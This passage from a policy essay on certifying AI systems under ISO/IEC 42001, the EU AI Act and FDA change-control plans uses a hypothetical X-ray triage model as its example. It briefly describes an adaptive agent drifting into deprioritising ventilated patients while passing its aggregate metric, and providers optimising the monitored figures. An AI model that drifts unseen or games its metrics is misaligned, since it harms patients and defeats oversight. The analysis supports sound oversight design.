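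But monitoring also requires the company to decide how to measure accuracy and how large a drop counts as a problem. If no agreed measure exists, the company picks its own. A management system therefore can't supply the missing threshold. It leaves that choice to the company, and the auditor checks that the company made it in an orderly way. Kuch and Kirmes say in the body of their paper that a management system fills the gap only indirectly and to a certain extent, which is easier to defend than their conclusion.

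Much of what Kuch and Kirmes want monitored also happens at the hospital. They recognise that an auditor can examine the organisation that uses the AI as well as the one that provides it, but a certificate held by the triage company covers only that company. The hospital's IT department can still raise the alert threshold. To get the protection Kuch and Kirmes describe, both organisations would need a working management system and would have to tell each other what they saw.

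A weaker version of their claim seems right. For an opaque system that changes often, a management-system audit provides evidence of how the company is likely to handle future versions and failures, which a test cannot provide. The hospital needs that evidence as well as the test.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

Most of these certificates are based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It follows the pattern of older standards for quality and information security. An organisation has to define which of its activities its management system covers, make people responsible for them, assess the risks of its AI and consider the consequences for individuals and society. It also has to keep records, audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as where data came from, how the organisation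 tests its systems and how it reports incidents. The organisation states which controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out.

The first audit has two stages. Auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready, then check whether its staff do what the documents say. At the triage company, an auditor might pick version 3.2 and check who approved the new images, which tests the engineers ran, what result the company required and who signed the release. She might find that the manager signed two days before the tests finished. If she judged that a major failure, the company would have to correct it before receiving the certificate.

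Kuch and Kirmes say that a company needs an accredited body to certify its AI management system. That body has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. ISO/IEC published 42006 in 2025, and DAkkS helped to draft it. The 2024 working draft on scheme design had less strict requirements for certifiers. It listed three ways for a certifier to show its competence: accreditation, peer assessment, or self-declaration. If a scheme accepted self-declaration, buyers would have to trust a company on the word of a certifier whose competence no one else had to check.

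A certificate lasts three years under ISO/IEC 17021-1. The auditors must return within twelve months of the certification decision and then at least once in each calendar year, until a fuller audit renews the certificate. Over the three years, the triage company would release about twelve versions if it retrained quarterly and more than a thousand if it retrained nightly. The auditors could follow the history of only a handful of the nightly versions.

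### What the certificate leaves out, and where the mark may appear

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not attest how any product behaves. The auditor reads the company's test results but does not run the model. Suppose a company decides its model need only find 80 per cent of collapsed lungs, records its reasons and checks every version against that figure. A competent auditor should ask how the figure fits the risks the company identified. But the standard contains no figure to compare it with, so a model that misses one collapsed lung in five could reach hospitals from a company with a valid certificate.

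Some of the specialists who commented on the 2024 working draft objected to management-system certificates because an organisation defines its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and both may fall short of what other people would accept. They wanted schemes to concentrate on the AI system.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids a company to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or to use the mark in any other way that people could take to mean the product conforms. The company may state on the packaging that its management system is certified. The statement must name the company, the standard and the certification body, and must not imply that the product is certified.

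These rules suit packaged goods, but the triage model is software with a login screen, a settings page and a sales page. A badge on the login screen plainly breaks the rule, since the radiologist sees it every time she opens the product. A sentence on the company's "About us" page is fine. A badge beside the accuracy figures on the sales page would wrongly suggest that the figures were certified, even if the small print were perfect.

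The scope on a certificate can mislead in a similar way. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Naming the services is good practice because it shows customers that Amazon's other AI products aren't covered, but it also makes the certificate look like four product certificates. A customer who sees Amazon Transcribe on the list might think an auditor had measured how often it transcribes speech incorrectly, when the certificate concerns how Amazon manages the service.

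Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had received an accredited certificate. A certificate issued then can run until early 2028 if the company passes yearly audits, and Anthropic has already released several generations of Claude since. Because the certificate doesn't describe any of those models, it can stay valid through the releases, which a certificate tied to one model version could not.

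The triage company might truthfully say, "In June, auditors found that our management system for developing and maintaining our chest X-ray model met ISO/IEC 42001. They did not test the model."

### The European standards and their status

If agreed measures arrive, many will come through the European Union. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects on which the Commission has requested standards, including accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

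In practice, Europe has begun with the organisation, as Kuch and Kirmes would have expected. The first of these standards to arrive, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The Official Journal has since cited it, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applied. A provider can now claim the presumption of conformity for its quality system, while most of the standards for judging its product are still drafts.

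An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same benefit. The Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. According to the JRC, existing ISO/IEC work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims often coincide, since a company that harms patients will lose customers, but they diverge when harm is hard to trace. If the triage model delays treatment for a few patients a year and nobody connects the delays with the model, the company suffers nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider effects on individuals, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it influences which risks a company looks for first.

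The standards that matter most to an assessor of the triage model had the following status at the end of 2026. "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The dates for the drafts come from DIN (2026) for risk management and from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* for logging and *prEN 18282* for cybersecurity. The dates for ISO/IEC 42007, which developed from the 2024 working draft, come from DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) and DAkkS.

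| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Submitted for enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
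| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Designing certification schemes for AI | Public enquiry closed on 3 November 2026; publication expected in late 2027 |

The drafts on computer vision and bias would help the hospital most, because they could give a laboratory a method for comparing misses in men and women. But even these drafts may let the company decide how large a difference is acceptable.

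The programme is late, and the standards bodies have taken unusual steps to speed it up. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, which the cybersecurity draft will miss if the January forecast is right. Members and other interested parties can still comment during the enquiry. If the result is positive, the committee can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

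That is a reasonable response to a deadline, but the choice of measure can decide whether a model passes, as it did for the men and women above. If someone spots a flaw in the bias measure during the enquiry, it may not be fixed until a second version. Outsiders also want the process to be more transparent. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request that Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, made to the Commission on 27 November.

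### How ISO/IEC 42007 may treat updates

Kuch manages the ISO/IEC 42007 project, so she is helping to fill one of the gaps her paper identified. The standard will supplement ISO/IEC 17067, which leaves each scheme to set its own limit on changes.

The 2024 working draft proposed no such limit for AI. Under the heading on vulnerabilities, patches and updates, the drafters wrote, "Not sure how to tackle this." They asked how far a company could patch or improve a certified system before it stopped being the same system, and whether they should simply tell each scheme owner to write a rule. They also wondered whether a certificate might stay valid indefinitely unless the system became less robust or less secure. That would suit developers, but it would work only if somebody kept measuring both properties in an agreed way.

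The section on surveillance was a note telling the drafters to cover both periodic and continuous surveillance. The difference is large for a learning system. With yearly visits, the certifier would be about four releases behind the triage company. Continuous surveillance could mean automatically running every new version on a set of images held by the certification body, which would receive the scores before any hospital installs the update.

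An annex listed what a certificate might contain, including the system's unique identification, its intended users and uses, the uses it is not intended for, the expiry date and the date the next assessment is due. That list would be very useful to a hospital, but it omits how the assessor reached the finding, so a certificate based on documents and one based on tests could look identical.

ISO now lists the text as a Draft International Standard, a much later stage, and the final version may deal with updates properly. Still, the note weakens the claim that the procedures are largely in place. Assessors know how to audit a company, test a sample and issue a certificate, but in June 2024 the people writing the international guidance did not know what should happen to that certificate when the developer retrains the model.

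### When a well-run company releases a bad model

A company can do everything its auditors ask and still release a dangerous model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. Suppose version 3.3 has learned to look for the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Radiology researchers have found real models that do this. Many of the company's test images also come from patients who already have drains, so the scores are excellent. The release committee asks sensible questions, approves the version and files its minutes, and an auditor who followed the version's history would find nothing wrong. But in the emergency department, the patients who most need help have no drain yet, so the model leaves them in the ordinary queue.

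A laboratory with X-rays of untreated patients could find the fault in an afternoon. It would miss the fault if its images came from the same kind of source as the company's, so the objection also applies to product tests. But a good laboratory chooses its own images, while the auditor of a management system normally works with evidence the company has produced.

Defenders of organisational certificates can reply that no method catches every fault and that it matters how a company responds to the ones that get through. If a hospital complains that version 3.3 missed a collapsed lung, a well-run company logs the complaint, searches for similar cases, discovers the problem with the drains, withdraws the version and adds untreated patients to its tests, while a badly run one apologises and closes the ticket. The certificate doesn't show whether version 3.3 works, but it is evidence that the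 company will respond in the first way, which can save lives.

This is a good reply when somebody notices the failure, but with triage they often won't. If the model overlooks a patient with a collapsed lung, the patient waits two hours longer before a radiologist finds it, and the hospital attributes the delay to a busy night. The reply also depends on the company being honest. The French firm PIP passed audits of its quality system while it was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone.

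The objection matters more as the possible harm grows, and from 2028 Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes this as the first such requirement in an American state law. Comparable state laws require developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. If the Illinois auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed such a framework, they will face the same difficulty as the auditor at the triage company, since a developer that promises little can easily keep its word. Publication would help, because outsiders could read the promises and complain that they are too weak, whereas companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually keep their risk criteria private.

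The most promising answer to the objection is to combine the audit with a test of the product. Some commentators on the 2024 working draft called this the strongest arrangement, and its drafters proposed the name "joint certification". Others replied that a new name would only confuse people, because many product schemes already assess the management system. They had a point, since type 5 schemes have long combined product tests with such audits.

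The certification body could audit the triage company's management system once a year and also pick one of that year's versions without warning. A laboratory would then test that version on images the company had never seen. This would require one laboratory test a year, whereas certifying every quarterly release would require four. The result would describe only the version tested, but the company could not know in advance which one would be picked, so it would have a reason to take care with all of them.

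## The case for certifying how the system may change

A surprise test once a year gives the triage company a reason to be careful, but most of its releases reach hospitals without an outside test. A certificate can cover every release if the assessor approves the changes in advance. The company writes down which changes it intends to make and what test each new version must pass. The assessor examines the plan and the current version, and the certificate then also covers every later version that stays within the plan.

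Such a certificate might read: "Version 3.1 met these requirements on 3 June. The company may retrain it on new X-rays of adults and release any version that passes the attached test." Hospitals would not have to wait a month for a decision on each release, because the assessor would have settled the terms before retraining began. The certificate would also contain figures about the model, unlike a certificate for the company's management system.

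The assessor is vouching for the limits and the test, not for version 3.4, which doesn't exist yet. The certificate is therefore worth having only if the limits are tight enough that any version inside them would be acceptable, and if someone runs the test honestly.

### Who assesses a system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act allows some changes to be approved in advance, as part of its broader rules on who assesses which systems. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which it identifies in two ways. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and identifying people from their faces.

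*Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the procedure for each group. A provider may assess its own biometric system if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The Official Journal has so far cited only the harmonised standard on quality management, so a biometric provider starting today would need a notified body.

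For every other use in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants can therefore sell it based on the company's own assessment. The Commission may later require notified bodies to assess these systems too, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

Regulated products follow the procedure in their own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The triage model is probably both a regulated product and an Annex III system, because it is a medical device and Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the provider to follow the product law in such cases. The triage company could have assessed an Annex III system itself, but under medical device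 law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment almost always needs assessment by a notified body.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

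These dates also come from the July amendment. The original Act would have applied the requirements to Annex III uses from August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. Lawmakers postponed both dates because the standards and the national authorities were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

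Companies may go on selling models they first released before these dates, without any assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. But a private hospital that bought version 3.1 in 2029 could lawfully receive a model that nobody had assessed against the AI requirements. The exemption suits lifts better than learning systems, because a company that keeps improving its model will eventually need an assessment, while a competitor can avoid one by freezing an old model, even as the patients and X-ray machines around it change.

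### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change made after a system's release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that was assessed. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment even if it stays with the hospital that already uses it.

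Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Under *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, those changes must also have been assessed at the time. The recital describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

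The triage model may not qualify, because it doesn't adapt by itself in the hospital. Engineers retrain it at the office every quarter and ship the result. But the company can probably rely on the definition instead, since a retraining that it planned and had assessed is not an unforeseen change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, reads the law the same way. Its example is a hospital system that estimates surgical risk, which the provider recalibrates on newer patients under a change plan declared in advance. CERRE thinks this update, judged on its own, would probably not be a substantial modification.

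Other cases are harder. CERRE describes a company that uses software to rank job applicants and retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications. Retraining may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. The company might also lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. The hospital that raises the alert threshold on the triage model is in the same position. If its change counts as a substantial modification, the hospital can legally become the system's provider and take on a provider's duties. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on these questions.

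CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define planned changes, since the first assessment decides what counts as planned. The cost of compliance gives them a reason to define those changes broadly. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and they expect some firms to respond by following the letter of the law while defeating its aim. A plan that reads "we will retrain the model as needed to maintain performance" would cover almost any change. An assessor should reject such a plan, but most Annex III providers assess their own systems.

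A provider has less discretion when a notified body assesses its system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which sets out the procedure for biometric systems, the provider must report any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A self-assessing provider makes this judgement about its own product, at its own expense.

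### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, expects far more detail about a planned change. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an earlier FDA framework that combined a list of the changes a manufacturer expected to make, a protocol for making them safely, and monitoring in real use. Congress gave the approach a legal basis in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on AI devices two years later. The result is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device.

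A plan starts by describing the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining a model to work with images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer also states whether updates will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

The modification protocol comes next. It covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep test data separate from training data, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. Finally, in an impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the modified device with the original, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The manufacturer also assesses the changes in combination, since two harmless updates can interact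 badly.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer cannot release a version that fails the protocol's tests.

The FDA does not license a mark, but a certification scheme could copy the arrangement. Its weakness for that purpose is that an independent body approves the limits, but the manufacturer (the "first party" in conformity assessment) tests each new version and reports that it has stayed within them. A certification body can fix this by keeping the test images and running the test itself.

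### A plan for the triage model

A short plan for version 3.1 might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What the company and the certification body agree |
|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The model orders adult emergency chest X-rays for a radiologist, who reads all of them. The alert threshold stays the same. |
| Planned change | The company retrains the model once a quarter on new X-rays of adults, from types of machine already in the training data. |
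| Test | The certification body runs each version on 4,000 X-rays that the company has not seen. Of these, 1,000 show a collapsed lung, 200 of them in patients with pacemakers. |
| Limits | The model flags at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs. Among patients with pacemakers it falls at most two percentage points below version 3.1. It raises false alarms on at most 6 per cent of the other 3,000 images. |
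| Impact assessment | The main risk is that retraining costs the model an ability and a better average hides the loss, so patients with pacemakers have a limit of their own. |
| Release | Hospitals receive the results with the update and can return to the previous version. |

Version 3.1 flagged 960 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs (96 per cent), including 188 of the 200 in patients with pacemakers (94 per cent), and raised 150 false alarms. The company retrains it on last quarter's images and submits version 3.2, which flags 970 collapsed lungs (97 per cent), including 186 in patients with pacemakers (93 per cent), and raises 165 false alarms (5.5 per cent). Version 3.2 passes even though it does slightly worse for patients with pacemakers, and the certificate covers it from that afternoon. If it had flagged only 180 of the collapsed lungs in those patients (90 per cent), the company would have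 had to hold it back despite the better average.

Then the company builds version 3.3, which removes normal-looking X-rays from the urgent queue. Radiologists have been asking for this, and version 3.3 passes every test in the plan. The change is still forbidden because it alters how the system is used. When earlier versions missed a collapsed lung, the patient lost priority in the queue, but now a miss could mean that nobody looks at the X-ray until the next day. The certification body accepted a limit of 95 per cent for the first kind of mistake and never considered the second. Version 3.3 needs a new assessment, probably with a much stricter limit.

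The plan compares each version with version 3.1, not with the release before it. If it instead allowed a loss of two points from one release to the next, the figure for pacemakers could fall from 94 to 70 per cent over twelve quarterly releases without a failed test.

Two percentage points of 200 patients is four people, so luck in the choice of images could decide whether a version passes. The images also become less useful each time they are used, because even if the company sees only its scores, after a dozen attempts it will have a fair idea of what raises them. The certification body should add more patients with pacemakers and replace some of the images every year, scoring version 3.1 again on the new ones.

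### The same update under European medical device law

In the United States, an FDA-authorised plan like this would let the company release version 3.2 as soon as it passed. In Europe, the AI Act would probably also treat the retraining as a planned change. But the triage model is a medical device as well, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no exemption for planned changes.

Under that regulation, a manufacturer needs approval from the notified body that certified a device's technical documentation before making a change that could affect the device's safety or performance. The body must decide for each change whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. Retraining is meant to affect performance, so the manufacturer could hardly argue that it needs no approval.

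The AI Act does not remove this duty. It applies parts of Annex VII to regulated products, including the notified body's access to training data and, since the July amendment, its periodic audits. It does not apply the paragraph on changes to the AI system, so the notified body's power over changes to a medical device comes from medical device law, and an exemption in the AI Act cannot waive it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules, partly to let manufacturers and notified bodies agree on change plans in advance.

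One advantage of the European rule is that an outsider reviews each important change before it reaches patients. But as with certifying single versions, a hospital has to wait for an improved model while the assessor reviews the file. A well-written plan would help even here, because the notified body would already know the test and could concentrate on the results.

### When an updated system is still the same system

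A change plan assumes that people can tell whether the system is still the one the assessor approved. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital where they can't agree. A system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and introduces a new kind of explanation. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. The provider has sold twelve licences in the country, so eleven other institutions may soon face the same question.

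Ferrario draws on the philosophy of artefacts to argue that an AI system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define its proper working, and how well it meets them. By this test, the hospital's system became a different system when the provider added the age constraints, unless the provider had planned for them.

The test is useful because the provider must first write down what it means for the system to work properly. But taken literally, it treats a version that works better as a different system, and no hospital would want to lose a certificate over an improvement. Ferrario also combines the requirements into one overall level, which can hide worse performance for patients with pacemakers. Separate limits, like those in the plan above, avoid both problems. A certifier only needs to decide whether the evidence and the limits still apply to version 3.2, not whether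 it is the same system as 3.1.

Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, which a plan leaves open. He finds no test for this in the Act for systems outside the product laws. If one hospital reports that the triage model overlooks collapsed lungs in very thin patients, the company needs to know whether it must warn other hospitals that run the model with different thresholds or after fine-tuning. The safe rule is to assume that related copies share a fault until a test shows otherwise. A scheme can include this rule if the company records which configuration each hospital runs.

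### Drift that nobody described in advance

Retraining happens on a known date, and engineers can compare the system before and after. Some systems also change while they work. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, may store what it learned from earlier tasks and behave differently next time.

Suppose the company turns the triage model into an agent that learns from the radiologists' corrections. Under the plan, the ranking will adapt to local practice and the agent will always flag at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs. At one hospital, radiologists tend to leave ventilated patients until later because the intensive care staff are already watching them. The agent learns to rank every ventilated patient lower, including those who have just arrived in the emergency department. It still flags more than 95 per cent of collapsed lungs overall.

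The company foresaw that the ranking would adapt, but not how. On a generous reading of the Act, the limit is enough to make the change "pre-determined". On a strict reading, a provider cannot have pre-determined a change that it could not have described. The strict reading fits the word better, but it would exclude from the exemption most systems that actually learn in use, which are the ones the exemption exists for.

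A provider can reasonably specify limits instead of exact changes if the limits cover every result that matters and the provider can show, for each change, that the system stayed within them. The limits in this example were inadequate because none covered ventilated patients.

Showing that the system stayed within its limits requires a record of how it changed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. It also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes during use. The paper's conclusion about drift would not rule out an agent that saves a copy of its memory every night and reruns the certification test on it. This would take far more resources for a large agent than for one that ranks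 X-rays, which would need few.

### Users who lose track of updates

A permitted update can improve a model and still cause mistakes. A fold of skin on an X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. Over several months, a radiologist learns that version 3.1 often raises false alarms over skin folds, so she stops hurrying when it flags an image that shows one. Version 3.2 largely fixes the problem, and its alerts on such images now usually mean a real collapsed lung, but she goes on discounting them because nobody has told her about the change.

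Ferrario and Hatherley study this problem, which they call update opacity. It arises when a model's users cannot say why the current version gives a different answer from the previous one on the same input. The company may have kept no usable record of the change. It may have put the record in a file the radiologist never sees, or written it in language only an engineer could use. Even a clear note is useless if she has no time to read it.

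Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure within the range of permitted change, because they argue that announcing every change would soon overwhelm users. An update that crosses a threshold does not need a new assessment, but the people it affects have to hear about it. Different groups would get different information. For version 3.2, the radiologists might see one sentence on the login screen about skin folds, while the IT department would get the full list of changes.

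This framework belongs in any change plan, although it is not the result of a trial and somebody still has to set the thresholds. The assessor who approved version 3.1 presumably counted on radiologists to catch some of its mistakes, and they can do that only if they know what kinds of mistakes the system makes now.

### Turning a legal duty into a continuous check

A change plan covers the testing of each version before release, but not what happens afterwards, when a hospital buys new machines or its patients change. The European standards organisation ETSI addresses this in its specification TS 104 008, which describes "continuous auditing-based conformity assessment". This method is meant to turn requirements into measurements that software can repeat, so that the assessment continues for as long as people use the system.

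The first and hardest step is to turn the legal duty into something software can measure. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and people have to decide what that means because software can't measure "appropriate". For the triage model, they might define accuracy as finding collapsed lungs in adults. The metric could be the share of radiologist-confirmed collapsed lungs from the past month that the model had flagged, with a threshold of 95 per cent. A computer can then repeat the calculation every night, though it will also repeat any mistake in the choice of metric.

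The evidence, such as test results, version records and operating logs, comes from systems that the company and the hospitals already run. In the triage case, software would match each radiologist's report to the model's ranking of the same image. An assessment can run at fixed intervals or after an event such as a new release. If the company calculates the figures and nobody checks them, the assessment is still first-party, however often it runs.

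Small numbers make it hard to tell a real decline from chance. If a hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a month, one miss brings the model down to 90 per cent, below the threshold. A model that finds 96 per cent in the long run would miss at least one in ten about one month in three, so the alarm would often go off when the model had not got worse. Pooling forty hospitals gives 400 cases a month, enough to notice a real decline quickly. But the pooled figure could hide a drop in accuracy at one hospital caused by a new X-ray machine. A good scheme would set a monthly limit for the pool and check each hospital over a longer period.

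When a result breaches the threshold, the provider has to find and correct the cause, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the problem persists. The certification body should also be able to suspend the mark at once without obliging the hospital to switch off the model, because switching it off would put patients back in order of arrival, which could be more dangerous than a ranking that has become slightly worse. If the fault came with an update, going back to the previous version will often be best.

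### How long certificates last and what ends them

Schemes differ widely in how long a certificate can last. Under the AI Act, notified bodies' certificates are valid for up to five years for systems covered by Annex I and up to four for those covered by Annex III (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 44*). AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is much stricter. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents.

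| Certificate | Longest validity | Checks before it expires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, products in Annex I | Five years | Periodic audits, with further tests if the notified body wants them |
| AI Act, uses in Annex III | Four years | Periodic audits, with further tests if the notified body wants them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Three years | Yearly audits |
| AIUC-1 | One year | Technical tests every quarter |

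A company that retrains every quarter releases twenty versions in five years. Under the AI Act, the notified body might test only a few of them, depending on how it assesses the planned changes. Whether a testing interval is short or long depends on how often the system is updated. Quarterly tests would cover each of the triage company's releases, but only about one in thirteen versions of an agent that its developer updates every week.

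Certificates can also end early. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. It must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. But the notified body can act only once it learns of the fault. Between audits it depends largely on the provider to report changes, and the provider may not know that anything has gone wrong.

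An expiry date is cruder, but it works even when nobody has noticed a fault. A scheme for learning systems should have both an expiry date, no more than a year or so away, and a list of events that suspend the certificate sooner. For the triage model, the list could include a release outside the plan, a missed test, a breach the company has not corrected within a month, and the death of a patient whose collapsed lung the model failed to detect. A new type of X-ray machine at one hospital could suspend the certificate for that hospital only.

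### What a monitor does not measure

Critics of continuous assessment can reply that a monitor tracks only what someone chose to measure. A hospital may see good figures and conclude that all is well while patients are harmed in a way the monitor doesn't measure. The risk grows with time, because a company that knows which figures decide its certificate will work to improve those figures.

Monitoring works better for the triage model than this suggests. An overlooked collapsed lung may prompt no complaint, but a radiologist eventually reads the X-ray, and software that compares her report with the model's ranking will count the case as a miss. Twenty such cases across forty hospitals form a pattern that staff on any one ward could not have seen.

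The comparison fails when the records are wrong or incomplete. If the radiologist overlooks the collapsed lung too, the software counts the model's mistake as a success. If the hospital's files don't show who has a pacemaker, nobody can calculate a figure for those patients. A certification body can reduce these gaps, and restore something of Isambert's boiler inspections, by having an independent radiologist reread a few hundred randomly chosen X-rays each year. She should look for anything odd in the ranking, without a list of metrics, and her findings should lead to new metrics.

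Monitoring one system can miss harm that appears in another. CERRE extends its example of the surgical risk score to a hospital where the score feeds into other vendors' systems. One suggests doses of anaesthetic, and another monitors patients on the ward after surgery, with tighter alarm limits for those scored as high-risk. The provider of the risk score recalibrates it under its change plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score now corresponds to a different group of patients, so the ward system may be working with inputs outside the range its developer tested. Its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that system.

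Every vendor in that example could have an honest certificate and a monitor showing that its own system was within limits. Only the hospital can see the whole chain. It would have to run the updated risk score alongside the old one for a few weeks, compare how the ward alarms respond to each, and hold back the update if the alarms stop going off for patients who need them. To make that possible, the change plan for the risk score should require the provider to tell hospitals before an update and keep the old version running until they have finished the comparison.

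## The case for stating a measured failure rate

The certificates described so far state only that the version, the company or the change plan met the requirements. A measured failure rate would be more useful to a hospital deciding how far to rely on the triage model. Suppose the certificate read: "Version 3.1, at the standard alert threshold, misses at most 5.2 per cent of collapsed lungs in adult emergency patients, at 95 per cent confidence, on the evidence of 1,000 cases drawn at random in May. Valid until 30 September." A radiology manager could use that figure to judge how closely her staff need to watch the rest of the queue. She could also compare it with a rival model's figure, which she could not do if both certificates recorded only a pass.

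A failure-rate claim gives a rate that failures do not exceed, along with the conditions and the level of confidence. Supporters think it is the most honest claim a mark can carry, because it makes clear that the system fails. It is also easy to get wrong, because the rate depends on how the testers chose their test cases.

### Drawing a fair sample

The Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and machine-learning researchers in Linz have built a scheme around measured performance. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms set out the reasoning in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), while the EU AI Act was still a draft. They complained that the draft demanded a huge volume of documents but no testable level of quality. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee a correct output for any particular input, so a model can handle three or four X-rays correctly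 and fail on another that lies between them. Nobody can predict such failures by analysis, so somebody has to count them, much as a drug trial counts the patients who recover.

To count failures properly, the developer first defines the domain of use precisely enough to draw random cases from it, and sets a minimum performance based on the harm that failures would do. Testers then draw a fresh random sample and check whether the model meets the minimum.

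The hard part is writing the definition. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), who describe a later version of the scheme in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, want it to cover the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the procedure for drawing samples. For the triage model, the procedure might be to list every adult emergency patient with a confirmed collapsed lung at two hundred hospitals in May and pick 1,000 of them by lottery. Because the definition is written in ordinary words, people can disagree about whether it includes, for example, a patient who arrived from another hospital with a drain already in place. Schweighofer and colleagues appeal to what an average informed user would understand, a standard like the one courts use in product liability cases.

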